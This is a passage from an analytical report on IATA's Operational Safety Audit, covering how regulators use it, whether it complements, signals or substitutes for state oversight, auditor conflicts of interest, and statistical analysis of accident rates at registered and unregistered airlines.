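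Britain kept this rule when it left the EU. UK CAA's *ORO.AOC.115 Code-share agreements* requires a British airline to have "verified that the third country operator complies with the applicable ICAO standards" before it signs. UK CAA's accompanying guidance, *AMC2 ORO.AOC.115(b) Code-share agreements*, adds that using an outside auditor "does not exempt the UK operator from its responsibility", and that the airline should give the regulator the full audit report if asked. A regulator under this rule can therefore see as much as the FAA can, but only if it asks.

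National authorities can endorse IOSA within this framework. Croatia's civil aviation agency, CCAA, tells airlines in its guidance that IOSA is "to be regarded as the default standard" for code-share audits. An airline may still do its own audit or hire someone else to do one, provided the audit covers at least the same ICAO standards and the airline shows that it is as thorough as IOSA.

A foreign airline that flies to the EU also needs a third country operator authorisation from EASA. If it carries a European partner's code, it must satisfy the code-share rules as well. IATA says that EASA uses IOSA in the authorisation process. An IOSA registration is only part of the evidence, and EASA makes the decision itself. IATA also says that national authorities in the EU can take IOSA into account when they decide how often to inspect an airline, under the EU's system of risk-based oversight.

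Regulators elsewhere have borrowed from both models. China's aviation authority has included IOSA in its guidance on auditing foreign code-share partners. In March 2020 the United Arab Emirates agreed to recognise the audit as "an acceptable means of compliance" with its regulations, according to IATA (2020). An acceptable means of compliance is a method a regulator has approved in advance for meeting a rule, and an airline can usually propose another. This agreement goes further than the code-share rules because it concerns the regulator's general oversight, not just the choice of a foreign partner. But it describes the audit as complementing that oversight, which implies that inspections continue.

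### Agreements to use the audit as evidence

Most of IATA's recent agreements with governments are looser than a mandate or an acceptance rule. In a typical one, signed in September 2024, IATA and Brazil's aviation authority, ANAC, agreed that IOSA insights "will be used to complement ANAC's regulatory oversight activities". The wording does not excuse any airline from an inspection or oblige ANAC to act on what it learns.

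Two more agreements followed during ICAO's Assembly in September 2025. Oman's is meant to align state oversight with the requirements of IATA's programmes and to introduce risk-based auditing, according to *The Sultanate of Oman Signs a Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) by Oman's Civil Aviation Authority. This is unusual because the government is adapting its inspections to a trade association's audit. Egypt's agreement, reported in Attia's *Egypt signs strategic MoU with IATA to enhance aviation safety* (2025), came nearly twenty years after the country announced its mandate.

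By June 2026, IATA's list of such agreements covered 31 authorities, including those of Germany, Spain, Australia, Singapore, Nigeria and Iran. Brazil is missing from it, so the list may be incomplete. The number is weak evidence of what regulators do in practice, because IATA describes the agreements as documents that "acknowledge the benefits of IOSA", and a regulator could sign one without changing anything it does.

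IATA's *Industry Assessment Programs* (2025), a paper for the ICAO Assembly, describes how a regulator could use audit results to fill gaps in what it knows about an airline, support its decisions on foreign operators and leases, and send its inspectors where they are most needed. An authority with few inspectors might, for example, visit an airline with poor results on pilot training before one with a good record.

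But to do that, the inspectors need the report, not just the registry entry. In 2024 IATA launched an online platform, IATA Connect, through which it planned to let authorities read audit reports. In mid-2025 it still described their access as a future feature. Its June 2026 fact sheet lists regulators among the users, but each airline controls who sees its information, and the airlines that a regulator most needs to know about may be the least willing to share it.

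### The Abuja targets

African governments made the most ambitious commitment on IOSA. In the years before 2012, Africa had accident rates far above the world average and the world's lowest compliance with ICAO standards, according to ICAO's *Revised Abuja Safety Targets 2024* (2024). Ministers met in Abuja, Nigeria, in July 2012 to agree on a remedy.

At the meeting, ICAO and IATA jointly called on the ministers to adopt a plan running to 2015. One item was "Completion of an IATA Operational Safety Audit (IOSA) by all African carriers" (ICAO, 2012). So a UN agency was publicly asking governments to have every airline on the continent complete a trade association's audit. Six years earlier, African airlines had led the opposition to making the same audit compulsory for IATA's members.

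The ministers adopted a declaration and a set of safety targets. According to International Airport Review, the declaration and targets committed governments to creating a framework for recognising IOSA and committed all African airlines to getting registered. In its January 2013 *Decision on the Report on the Ministerial Conference on Aviation Safety*, the African Union's Executive Council, made up of ministers from member states, endorsed the targets as "the continental framework" for meeting international standards.

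The targets were a political commitment, so an airline that ignored them broke no law unless its own government had passed one. Ministers did not agree on a penalty like the one IATA had used on its members. Some states took their own steps to meet the commitment. Rwanda, for instance, signed an agreement with IATA to develop a framework for using the audit alongside its own oversight. The closest thing to a sanction was the African Airlines Association's power to refuse membership to an airline without an audit.

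The plan that ICAO and IATA put to ministers also called for independent, properly funded aviation authorities and effective state oversight, so the targets were not meant to relieve governments of their own work. Those authorities would still need the airlines' consent or a national law to see the audit reports.

### ICAO's position

ICAO encourages states to use industry audits but does not let them hand over their responsibilities. Its Global Aviation Safety Plan names IOSA as one of six recognised industry assessment programmes and sets a target for more companies to take part in them. ICAO's manual for inspectors mentions such programmes as a source of audit information for states reviewing a lease or code-share. IATA has long asked for more, and in 2013 it invited the ICAO Assembly to encourage states to use IOSA as a complementary source of information.

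The ICAO Assembly of September and October 2025 responded cautiously to IATA's paper on the benefits of industry audits. The *Executive Committee Report* (2025) records only that the committee noted the paper, as is usual for papers submitted for information. The committee then sent the Assembly a draft resolution on ICAO's audits of states, which describes safety oversight as "the responsibility of Member States, both collectively and individually". The draft also acknowledges that audits by outside organisations, including IATA, have improved safety, and encourages states to make full use of available safety information in their oversight.

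South Africa urged ICAO to stop using outside audits and data when it assesses states, and to rely entirely on its own programme. The committee replied that ICAO uses outside information to decide which states to examine first and what to look at. But only ICAO's own audit, based on the evidence a state presents, can change that state's score. Brazil has agreed to treat IOSA in much the same way, as a guide to where its own auditors should look.

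## Three views of what the audit does

IATA, like ICAO, describes outside audits as a complement to state oversight. Two other views are more sceptical. One is that IOSA is mainly a signal that identifies airlines that were already safer. The other is that it acts as a substitute, because governments and partner airlines rely on the certificate and neglect their own checks. Only the complement view has clear published defenders, so the case for the other two has to draw on research into other industries and on remarks by people who work with the audit.

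### The audit as a complement

Jim Anderson of IATA told the 2010 symposium that states could use the audit "outside their own purview or jurisdiction". This is probably the strongest part of the case, because an auditor invited by the airline can inspect operations that a foreign inspector can't. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2005) explained that the FAA has no authority to inspect foreign aircraft that do not enter the United States. Until 2000, when a US airline wanted to sell seats on flights using such aircraft, the US government relied on the home country's oversight.

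Supporters also argue that the audit gives airlines a commercial reason to do more than the law requires. For example, IATA added a recommended practice that airlines run a programme to reduce runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle is on a runway when it should not be. Nick Lacey, whose firm carried out IOSA audits, said a US airline might care a great deal whether its partner had such a programme, even though no rule required one. United Airlines required every partner that flew in its livery to be registered. According to Rosenkrans, Anderson said IATA was surprised by how willing airlines were to adopt recommended practices.

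The audit can also cover practices before the law requires them. US Airways used it to check a safety management system that US rules did not yet require, and to check its operations after merging with America West. Lacey thought preparing for the audit was "probably" its main benefit. If he was right, much of the improvement happens before the auditors arrive, and a count of their Findings would not measure it.

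Since IOSA's early years, ICAO has given a platform to the view that the audit complements state oversight. ICAO (2006) published a conference paper encouraging all states to use IOSA data to "enhance and complement their own safety oversight capabilities".

The fullest academic defence is *The interaction of private and public regulatory governance*, a case study of IOSA and of IATA's system for sharing incident reports. It argues that private programmes complement public ones when industry and government want the same thing. Airlines and regulators both want to avoid crashes, since one airline's accident can damage the whole industry's reputation. A regulator with few inspectors also gains information it lacks the staff to collect.

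The study draws mostly on official reports, published interviews and earlier scholarship. This evidence shows that regulators accepted IOSA, but not whether they inspected airlines more or less afterwards. The study also allows for substitution. It concludes that private programmes can "complement or even replace" public ones, and says IOSA fitted in well largely because it replaced redundant government audit programmes. A defender of the substitution view could accept most of that but ask how anyone knew the government audits were redundant.

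### The audit as a signal

No one has clearly defended the signal view of IOSA in print, but the people who built and ran the audit supplied much of the argument for it. According to the case study, IATA officials designing the programme had a mantra that "every well managed airline would meet the IOSA standards". If so, a well-managed airline has little to change to pass, and the audit mostly lets it prove that it already met the standards.

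A signal works only if it is harder for a bad airline to obtain than for a good one. Lacey's firm had recorded from zero to more than 200 Findings in a first audit, and the airline with more than 200 failed to correct them in time. Many other airlines had a preparatory visit from the firm but never went on to the audit. These airlines stay off the registry, and any accidents they have count against the unregistered group. Registered airlines would then have a better safety record than the rest of the industry even if the audit had never changed any airline.

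Some airlines also seem to want registration for their reputation. American Eagle, a US regional carrier, was preparing for its audit in October 2010. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that, according to an American Eagle executive, the company had thought registration unnecessary until news stories began to question the safety of regional airlines. This is only one airline, and it may have improved its safety while preparing.

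Consumer sites also treat registration as a signal of safety, but they describe the audit as making airlines safer. AirlineRatings, a website that grades airlines, awards extra safety stars for passing it. Petersen (2023) wrote on the site, in *Which airlines have the lowest accident rates?*, that the audit "lowers the accident rate dramatically". Her evidence was IATA's comparison of registered and unregistered airlines, which would look much the same if safer airlines were more likely to register. IATA says only that registered airlines have a lower accident rate "in aggregate", but in the same statement it asks regulators to recognise the audit's "significant contribution to safety".

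The audit could still be useful if it only identified safer airlines and did not make them safer. If airlines choose partners from the registry, passengers and revenue move from dangerous carriers to safer ones. But registration is a coarse signal, since it does not show how many Findings an airline had to correct. King and Lenox warned in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that an industry standard can become a "smoke screen" that makes good and bad companies harder to tell apart.

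### The audit as a substitute

The substitution view has no clear published defender either. The academic case study acknowledges that "some may argue" that IOSA has crowded out government audits, but names no one who does. It takes the idea from a wider literature on private regulation, where some scholars hold that public and private authority compete, so one shrinks as the other grows.

The way IATA first marketed the audit offers some evidence for this view. According to Learmount, IATA told airlines that IOSA would save them money by making other audits unnecessary, and admitted that it had a "credibility problem" until the major regulators recognised it. At least one large airline wanted the audit to replace some state oversight. British Airways declined to apply at first, and its head of safety, Roger Whitefield, said part of the reason was that the UK regulator would not cut its own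 audits in return, so there was "no value for money in it".

Partner airlines were more willing to rely on the certificate. In 2010 Mark Lennon of British Airways said that his airline might judge some partners entirely on their registration and its own dealings with them, and "may never need to audit them". British Airways still reviewed how partners had corrected their Findings. The FAA's *Regulatory Oversight of Code-Sharing Arrangements* (2010), a presentation from the same symposium, listed two ways the agency assured the safety of foreign code-share partners: its rating of the foreign government, and the US airline's audit of its partner "through the IOSA process". Neither involves an FAA inspector examining the foreign airline.

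It is harder to show that anyone neglected a check they would otherwise have made. The FAA had no power to inspect many of these airlines, and one of IOSA's purposes was to cut duplicate audits between partners. Supporting the substitution view therefore requires evidence that a regulator or partner stopped doing something useful.

At the symposium, Deborah Hersman of the National Transportation Safety Board raised a crash that at first looks like such evidence. In February 2009 an aircraft flown by Colgan Air, a registered US airline, crashed near Buffalo, New York. IOSA and US military auditors had earlier found Colgan's internal evaluation programme ineffective. Hersman said an effective one might have caught problems with pilot training records. The FAA's inspector for Colgan knew about the audits but had no copies of the reports, and considered the IOSA Findings minor.

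However, the inspector paid the audit little attention, and the FAA gave inspectors like him no training or guidance on how to use it, so Colgan's pass does not seem to have made him relax. The case is better evidence against the complement view, because the FAA didn't have the audit report and so couldn't use it.

The case study also shows that a successful private scheme does not always make governments withdraw, though its example concerns incident reports and not audits. In 2014 the European Union passed a law to set up its own system for collecting and analysing incident reports, partly because regulators could not see all the data that airlines shared through IATA's system. IATA objected that airlines would report less if regulators could see everything.

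### The conflict of interest

All three views depend on whether the auditors report what they find. IATA's member airlines elect its board, and IATA needs them to remain members. It also collects the audit fee from the airline being audited. IATA could lose both members and income if an audit is strict.

The arrangement was worse in 2010, when an airline could choose its own audit firm and the auditors could sell the airline consulting during a preparatory visit before auditing it. A firm with a reputation for leniency might have won more business.

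IATA's reply consists mainly of rules and stated commitments. It promises to "protect and promote the integrity" of the programme and to keep strengthening its control over the audit process. *Hi Level Aviation Auditing Principles* (2025), from the aviation training company Sassofia, says IATA requires auditors to declare conflicts of interest and rotates them between audit cycles. These rules add to the two-year ban on auditing a former client. Audit firms also no longer compete for airlines' business, because IATA has taken over the audits.

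These rules deal with the individual auditor's conflict of interest better than with IATA's own. A stronger answer follows from the case study's point about shared goals. Airlines pay for the audit, but they also use the results to choose partners. Each airline might like a lenient audit for itself, but it needs strict audits of the airlines whose flights it sells. Two studies from other industries suggest what can happen when this interest in strict audits is weak or absent.

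### Responsible Care: an industry code without sanctions

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. In 1989 the main US trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Its six codes contained over 100 management practices. But companies set their own targets and assessed their own progress, and the association had never expelled one for falling short. A member of its board described the approach as gentle, with no tough enforcement behind it.

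King and Lenox compared companies inside and outside the programme, using the pollution reports that US plants must file with the government. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit in that year. The measure for each plant was

relative emissions = actual emissions − predicted emissions

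so a plant with a positive score was dirtier than its peers. They averaged these scores for each firm, giving more weight to larger plants, and tracked how the scores changed.

Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members, and members improved more slowly than non-members after the programme began. The gap in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. The study is therefore good evidence that the programme did not speed up members' progress, but weaker evidence that it slowed that progress. King and Lenox also noted that members might have appeared to pollute more because they reported their emissions more carefully.

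Later research on accidents was more favourable. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. To separate the programme's effect from differences in who joined, they used regulatory pressure over pollution, which made firms more likely to join but should not have affected accidents at their plants. By this method, membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3 per cent. When they matched members with similar non-members instead, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Both methods found a benefit, but its estimated size depends heavily on how researchers account for differences in who joined.

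The association made outside certification compulsory from 2005. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) compared members with non-members before and after the change and found no significant effect on accidents. An earlier version, *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014), suggested that certification helps mainly where a programme is failing. It cited evidence that members' pollution had risen relative to other plants' in the early years and fallen by more after certification, but that their accident record had already improved before certification.

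The programme does seem to have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to other companies after Responsible Care began. A trade association can protect its industry's reputation without making any plant safer, which is a reason to judge IOSA by accidents rather than by how many airlines and regulators endorse it.

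In both IOSA and Responsible Care, a trade association writes the standards, requires members to adopt them, and mostly specifies how a company should manage its work, not the results it must achieve. But IOSA has visiting auditors, compulsory corrections and a registry from which IATA can remove an airline. King and Lenox suggested that self-regulation may need sanctions administered by "informed outsiders". IOSA partly meets this need, since partner airlines can read the reports and refuse to code-share.

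Entry requirements also affect comparisons of members and non-members, because they influence who joins. Responsible Care had no test to pass and attracted heavier polluters, which had the most to gain from the industry's good name. IOSA's test discourages weak airlines from joining, which probably makes IOSA look more effective than it is.

### Gujarat: auditors who depend on the companies they judge

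*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested the conflict of interest directly. The Indian state of Gujarat requires its more polluting industrial plants to hire and pay private auditors, who measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a full set of measurements at a textile plant, the most common type in the study, would have cost about 40,000. Many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

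The researchers took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly placed about half under a new system for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20 per cent of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

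Under the old system, 29 per cent of readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. For particulate matter, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit, when 59 per cent actually did, according to a summary by Duflo and colleagues. Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report false compliance. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not simply come from using more honest auditors.

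Pollution at the plants in the new system fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. These were most at risk from an accurate report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations. More honest audits therefore seem to have reduced pollution because the state was ready to act on them. The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed.

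IOSA has adopted some of these features but not others:

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | IOSA today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who inspects | The company itself | A firm the plant hires | A randomly assigned firm | Auditors engaged by IATA |
| Who pays | The company | The plant | A central fund | The airline, through IATA |
| Check on the auditors | None | Very little | Outside engineers repeat 20 per cent of readings | IATA reviews selected reports and evaluates auditors |
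| Penalty for the company | Expulsion, never used | Fines or closure by the state | Fines or closure by the state | Loss of registration and, for members, of IATA membership |

For most of its history IOSA was closer to the old Gujarat system, but its auditors no longer depend on the airline to hire and pay them. IOSA still lacks routine repeat audits by an outside body with nothing to gain from a good result. Repeat audits would be harder to arrange than in Gujarat, where an engineer can measure a chimney's emissions again, because judging whether pilots follow a procedure is partly subjective.

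IATA's risk-based audits found more non-conformities, which fits the Gujarat result, since ending the commercial tie between airlines and audit firms may have caused some of the increase. But IATA changed the audit method at the same time, so it is impossible to say how much.

The comparison is limited because Gujarat's plants had no use for accurate reports on their neighbours, whereas airlines need accurate reports on their partners. The false reporting in Gujarat therefore cannot be used to estimate how many IOSA audits are wrong. It does show that formal safeguards are not enough, because the old system already certified auditors, limited them to three years at the same plant, and could withdraw their certification for false reports.

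### What each view predicts

The three views part on whether the audit itself lowers accidents and on whether states do less because of it.

| View | Does the audit lower accidents? | Do states do less because of it? |
|---|---|---|
| Complement | Yes. An airline's record improves as it prepares for the audit and stays registered. | No. Inspectors keep up their work and use the reports to direct it. |
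| Signal | Little or not at all. Registered airlines were already safer, and the gap shrinks when researchers compare similar airlines. | No clear prediction. |
| Substitute | Perhaps at audited airlines, but weaker outside checks cancel some or all of the gain. | Yes. Inspections fall after a state recognises the audit, and partner airlines look less closely too. |

Supporters of the complement view would expect the largest gains in countries with weak regulators. But the Gujarat result suggests that an audit works best when someone is ready to punish a bad report, and weak regulators often aren't. In those countries, the pressure on airlines would have to come from IATA and partner airlines, and an airline with few foreign partners would feel little of it.

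The substitution view also predicts less scrutiny of some airlines that are not on the registry. If a government cuts its inspection staff because its largest airlines have passed IOSA, the small domestic carriers that never took the audit lose state scrutiny and have no audit to replace it. A study of only registered airlines would miss this harm.

The signal and substitution views could both be right, since one is mainly about airlines and the other about governments. If so, states would be cutting back their inspections because of a certificate that had made no airline safer.

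## Whether the audit lowers accident rates

Airlines on the IOSA registry have had fewer accidents per flight than other airlines in every year since 2005. In 2025 they had 0.98 accidents per million flights, against 2.55 for unregistered airlines, according to IATA (2026). The longest comparison IATA has announced, from 2005 to about 2023, gives rates of 1.40 and 3.49. In both comparisons the unregistered rate is about two and a half times the registered one.

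IATA's *Fact Sheet Safety* (2024) presents the difference in accident rates between registered and unregistered airlines as a demonstration of the "positive results of IOSA". The gap is too large and persistent to be chance. But the two groups differ in many ways besides the audit, and IATA's detailed tables suggest that these differences account for much of the gap.

### What IATA counts

IATA includes commercial passenger and cargo flights by turbine-powered aircraft with a maximum take-off weight of at least 5,700 kilograms. It leaves out executive jets, military flights and test flights. An event on one of these flights is an accident if it kills someone, if the aircraft is a write-off, or if it causes major structural damage costing more than $1 million or 10 per cent of the aircraft's insured value, whichever is lower. The rate is

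accident rate = number of accidents ÷ millions of flights

where a flight is one take-off and landing.

Most of these accidents are non-fatal, including 43 of the 51 in 2025. The most common type that year was the tail strike, in which the tail scrapes the runway. Lithuania's Safety Investigation Division notes in *IATA Annual Safety Report* (2026) that IATA does not separate accidents from serious incidents.

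The measure probably understates the gap. IATA has not raised the $1 million threshold since 2005, so with inflation, less severe damage now counts. Expensive new jets cross the threshold easily, and registered airlines probably fly more of them. Accidents are also easier to miss in states with weak investigators. Only 19 per cent of investigations in Africa from 2019 to 2023 produced a completed report, compared with 63 per cent worldwide.

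The counts also change after publication. IATA first reported 30 accidents for 2023, a rate of 0.80. It now reports 42 and a rate of 1.16, after revising its definition of an accident and its estimate of the number of flights.

### One year worked through

For 2024, IATA (2025) originally reported 46 accidents in 40.6 million flights. Registered airlines had 27 accidents in 29.3 million flights and unregistered airlines had 19 in 11.2 million:

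- registered: 27 ÷ 29.3 = 0.92 per million
- unregistered: 19 ÷ 11.2 = 1.70 per million
- ratio: 1.70 ÷ 0.92 = 1.84

Counts this small vary a lot by chance. An airline group with a constant underlying risk might have 19 accidents one year and 13 or 25 the next. If accidents occur independently, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is approximately

√(1/27 + 1/19) = 0.30

and the 95 per cent interval for the ratio is

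1.84 × e^(±1.96 × 0.30), or about 1.02 to 3.3.

The 2024 figures are therefore compatible with unregistered airlines having anywhere from almost the same accident rate as registered ones to more than three times that rate. If the unregistered airlines had had one fewer accident, the interval would have included a ratio of 1, meaning equal rates.

A year later, IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) raised the 2024 total to 54 accidents and lowered the flight count to 37.9 million. The ratio calculated from the revised figures is about 2.2.

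| Period | Registered airlines | Unregistered airlines | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, as first published | 27 accidents, rate 0.92 | 19 accidents, rate 1.70 | 1.8 | 1.0 to 3.3 |
| 2024, as revised | 31 accidents, rate 1.09 | 23 accidents, rate about 2.4 | 2.2 | 1.3 to 3.8 |
| 2025 | 30 accidents, rate 0.98 | 21 accidents, rate 2.55 | 2.6 | 1.5 to 4.5 |
| 2021–2025 | about 120 accidents, rate 0.92 | about 100 accidents, rate 2.40 | 2.6 | 2.0 to 3.4 |

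Five years of data are enough to show that unregistered airlines have at least twice as many accidents per flight as registered ones. The intervals account only for chance, so the same difference could appear if the audit had no effect and safer airlines were more likely to take it.

### Fatal accidents

All five accidents that killed people on board in 2024 involved registered airlines, but this could be chance. Registered airlines made 72 per cent of the flights, so if they had the same risk per flight as unregistered airlines, there would be about a 20 per cent chance (0.72⁵) that all five accidents involved them.

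IATA suggested that unregistered airlines had no deaths on jets that year because of their "smaller fleets, regional or shorter operations". This is reasonable, but it means the two groups do different kinds of flying, which could also explain results that favour the registered airlines.

To compare deaths, IATA uses a measure called fatality risk. Each accident counts as the share of people on board who died, so one that kills half of them counts as 0.5. IATA adds these up and divides the total by the number of flights in millions. IATA reported that the result for unregistered airlines went from zero in 2024 to 0.45 in 2025, a change large enough to show that a single year's figure is weak evidence.

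From 2015 to 2024, fatality risk was 0.05 for registered airlines and 0.25 for unregistered ones, according to IATA's figures. This fivefold difference is larger than the difference for all accidents. For jets alone, the figures are 0.04 and 0.08, but they are based on the equivalent of only about nine and six total losses, too few to rule out equal risk.

With numbers this small, the classification of a single crash matters. The Cuban airline Cubana had leased an aircraft and its crew from Global Air, and the aircraft crashed in 2018. Security Magazine reported that IATA counted the accident as unregistered because Global Air was not on the registry, although Cubana was an IATA member. If IATA had assigned the accident to Cubana, the ten-year ratio for jets would be 1.6 instead of 2.1.

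### How a gap can appear when the audit does nothing

A selection effect is a difference between audited and unaudited airlines that existed before the audit. Suppose there are only two kinds of airline: well-run ones, which make 30 million flights a year and have one accident per million flights, and poorly run ones, which make 10 million flights and have four accidents per million. The audit changes nobody's behaviour, but well-run airlines pass more easily, so registered airlines make 90 per cent of the well-run group's flights and 20 per cent of the poorly run group's.

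| | Well-run airlines | Poorly run airlines | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered | 27 million flights, 27 accidents | 2 million flights, 8 accidents | 35 ÷ 29 = 1.21 |
| Unregistered | 3 million flights, 3 accidents | 8 million flights, 32 accidents | 35 ÷ 11 = 3.18 |

In this example, unregistered airlines have 2.6 times the accident rate of registered ones, the same ratio as in IATA's figures for 2025, even though the audit has prevented no accidents. Comparing only well-run airlines would show this, because they have the same rate whether or not they register, but nobody can directly observe which real airlines are well run.

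Several differences could produce this pattern:

- **Wealth.** An airline that can afford the audit and months of preparation can probably also afford better training, maintenance and management.
- **Fleet.** Poorer airlines tend to fly older aircraft with fewer automatic warnings. Five of the 51 accidents in 2025 involved Soviet-designed Antonov turboprops, flown by small operators.
- **Region.** From 2021 to 2025, African airlines had 9.37 accidents per million flights and North Asian airlines 0.18, a fiftyfold difference that no airline audit could plausibly explain.
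- **Routes.** Some airlines fly mostly to airports with short runways, poor lighting or obstacles nearby. IATA found that airport facilities contributed to 16 per cent of accidents in 2025.
- **Home regulator.** A strong regulator makes an airline safer and also makes the audit easier to pass, because the airline already meets most of the standards.

These differences overlap. A small airline in a poor country may have old turboprops, bad runways and a weak regulator all at once, so correcting for one of them removes only part of the selection effect.

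### Comparing similar aircraft

Turboprops have nearly four times as many accidents per flight as jets, and they make up a larger share of unregistered airlines' flights than of registered airlines' flights. IATA acknowledges this difference but overstates it by describing unregistered airlines' operations as mainly turboprop. Unregistered airlines made about 8.2 million flights in 2025, but all the world's airlines together made only about 3.7 million turboprop flights, so most of the unregistered airlines' flights must have been on jets.

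The tables behind IATA's 2024 figures give separate counts for jets and turboprops from 2011 to 2024. Over those years, the accident rate of unregistered airlines was 2.3 times that of registered ones for all aircraft, 1.5 times for jets and 2.0 times for turboprops. If unregistered airlines had kept their own accident rate for each type but flown the same mix of jets and turboprops as registered ones, the overall ratio would have been 1.6. Correcting for aircraft mix therefore removes more than half of the excess.

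The same tables also allow a comparison that IATA doesn't make. Some registered airlines are not IATA members. Subtracting the members' flights and accidents from those of all registered airlines leaves the registered non-members:

| Accidents per million flights, 2011–2024 | Jets | Turboprops | All aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| IATA members | 0.91 | 1.53 | 0.95 |
| Registered non-members | 1.56 | 4.39 | 2.00 |
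| Unregistered airlines | 1.54 | 5.04 | 2.64 |

For jets, registered non-members had almost the same accident rate as airlines that were not on the registry. IATA members had a much lower rate than either group. The audit alone cannot explain the members' lower rate, because the registered non-members had passed it too.

The subtraction assumes that every IATA member was on the registry. IATA says this only of members "capable of being IOSA-audited", so the middle row is approximate. Registered non-members may also fly in more difficult conditions than unregistered airlines, in which case the audit could be helping them without the figures showing it. Even so, the comparison casts serious doubt on treating the headline gap as the effect of the audit.

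### Comparing airlines in the same region

The gap also varies greatly by region. IATA gives these rates for 2019 to 2023, calculated before it raised its accident count for 2023:

| Region where the airline is based | Registered | Unregistered |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| North America | 1.11 | 1.40 |
| Asia-Pacific | 0.80 | 1.53 |
| North Asia | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 0.79 | 1.48 |
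| Latin America and the Caribbean | 0.89 | 4.78 |
| Commonwealth of Independent States | 1.43 | 6.87 |
| Africa | 3.14 | 11.80 |

In Europe, unregistered airlines had the lower accident rate, but they had only five accidents in five years. For Europe and North America combined, the rates were 0.99 for registered airlines and 0.94 for unregistered ones. The interval for the ratio of these two rates runs from about 0.6 to 1.5, so a moderate benefit from registration is possible, but the data show no sign of one.

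In Africa, Latin America and the Commonwealth of Independent States together, unregistered airlines had 5.3 times the accident rate of registered ones, and the lower end of the interval around that estimate is above 3. These three regions accounted for 16 per cent of unregistered airlines' flights but 58 per cent of their accidents.

The complement view predicts this pattern, but a selection effect would also produce it. Strong regulators hold even airlines that skip the audit to high standards. Where regulators are weak, the unregistered group includes airlines that could not pass the audit and that nobody else has made improve. The regional figures therefore show where the audit might be saving lives, but they don't establish that it is doing so.

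### What happened when the registry grew

The early years offer better evidence of selection. Registered airlines operated a quarter of the world's flights in 2005 and 58 per cent by 2008, as IATA's membership deadlines took effect.

The registry's accident rate rose as more airlines joined, as it would if the first to register were the safest. Registered airlines had 1.48 accidents per million flights in 2005 and 2006 and 2.53 in 2007 and 2008, an increase of 71 per cent, while the world rate rose by only 6 per cent. The airlines that volunteered early were probably already safer than those that joined under pressure, since it is hard to believe that the audit made airlines more dangerous.

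The final deadline, at the end of 2008, applied only to IATA's members, so comparing them with non-members gives a rough test of the audit's effect. If the audit reduces accidents, members' accident rates should have improved more than non-members' between the four years up to 2008 and the four years after.

| | 2005–2008 | 2009–2012 | Change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| IATA members | 90 accidents, rate 1.62 | 84 accidents, rate 1.31 | −19% |
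| Non-members | 356 accidents, rate 4.81 | 288 accidents, rate 3.98 | −17% |

Members' and non-members' accident rates improved by almost the same amount. The estimated effect of the requirement is a reduction of about 2 per cent in members' accident rate relative to non-members'. But the interval around that estimate runs from a 30 per cent reduction to a 37 per cent increase, so the test could easily have missed a worthwhile benefit.

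It also has several biases. Many members had already passed the audit before 2009, so the first period includes part of any benefit. Registered airlines also made about a third of non-members' flights in the second period. Both problems would make any benefit look smaller. But 21 airlines left IATA rather than complete the process, and if they were less safe than average, their departure improved the members' record without making any airline safer.

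### The evidence on audits of states

ICAO's audits of governments raise the same problem. In about 2011, ICAO reported that a state's score for implementing the required oversight "was shown to correlate with accident rates", according to the Flight Safety Foundation. This is plausible, and Africa, which has the highest accident rate, fits the pattern. Only 26 African countries had implemented at least 60 per cent of ICAO's standards at the end of 2017, the head of IATA said in remarks reported by Security Magazine.

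A correlation between states' oversight scores and accidents does not show that better oversight prevents accidents. Rich countries can pay for more inspectors, but they also have better airports and airlines with newer aircraft. To separate these influences, a study would have to compare states of similar wealth or follow the same states as their scores changed.

Small states make the audit's effect on accident rates difficult to measure. If a state's airlines make 50,000 flights a year and have five accidents per million flights, they will have one accident every four years on average. The state's rate will be zero in most years and 20 per million in a year with one accident. A researcher would need to combine data from many states and years to see a pattern.

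A state's score is also a poor guide to the safety of any particular airline. ICAO warns in its *Safety Audit Results* that even a significant safety concern about a state "does not necessarily indicate a particular safety deficiency" in its airlines. IOSA could add information if registration predicts accidents among airlines that share a regulator.

### What a better test would look like

Most published comparisons of accident rates at registered and unregistered airlines come from IATA, which runs the audit. No independent study seems to have followed individual airlines while controlling for fleet, region and regulator. Nobody seems to have published a proper test of the audit's effect using the deadline for IATA members to register.

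Such a test would start with the 172 members that were not yet on the registry in June 2006. Researchers would match each one with a non-member that did not take the audit but had a similar fleet, region and accident record, then compare how the two groups' accident rates changed. The first group would still include airlines that later left IATA, because otherwise the departure of weak airlines would look like an improvement.

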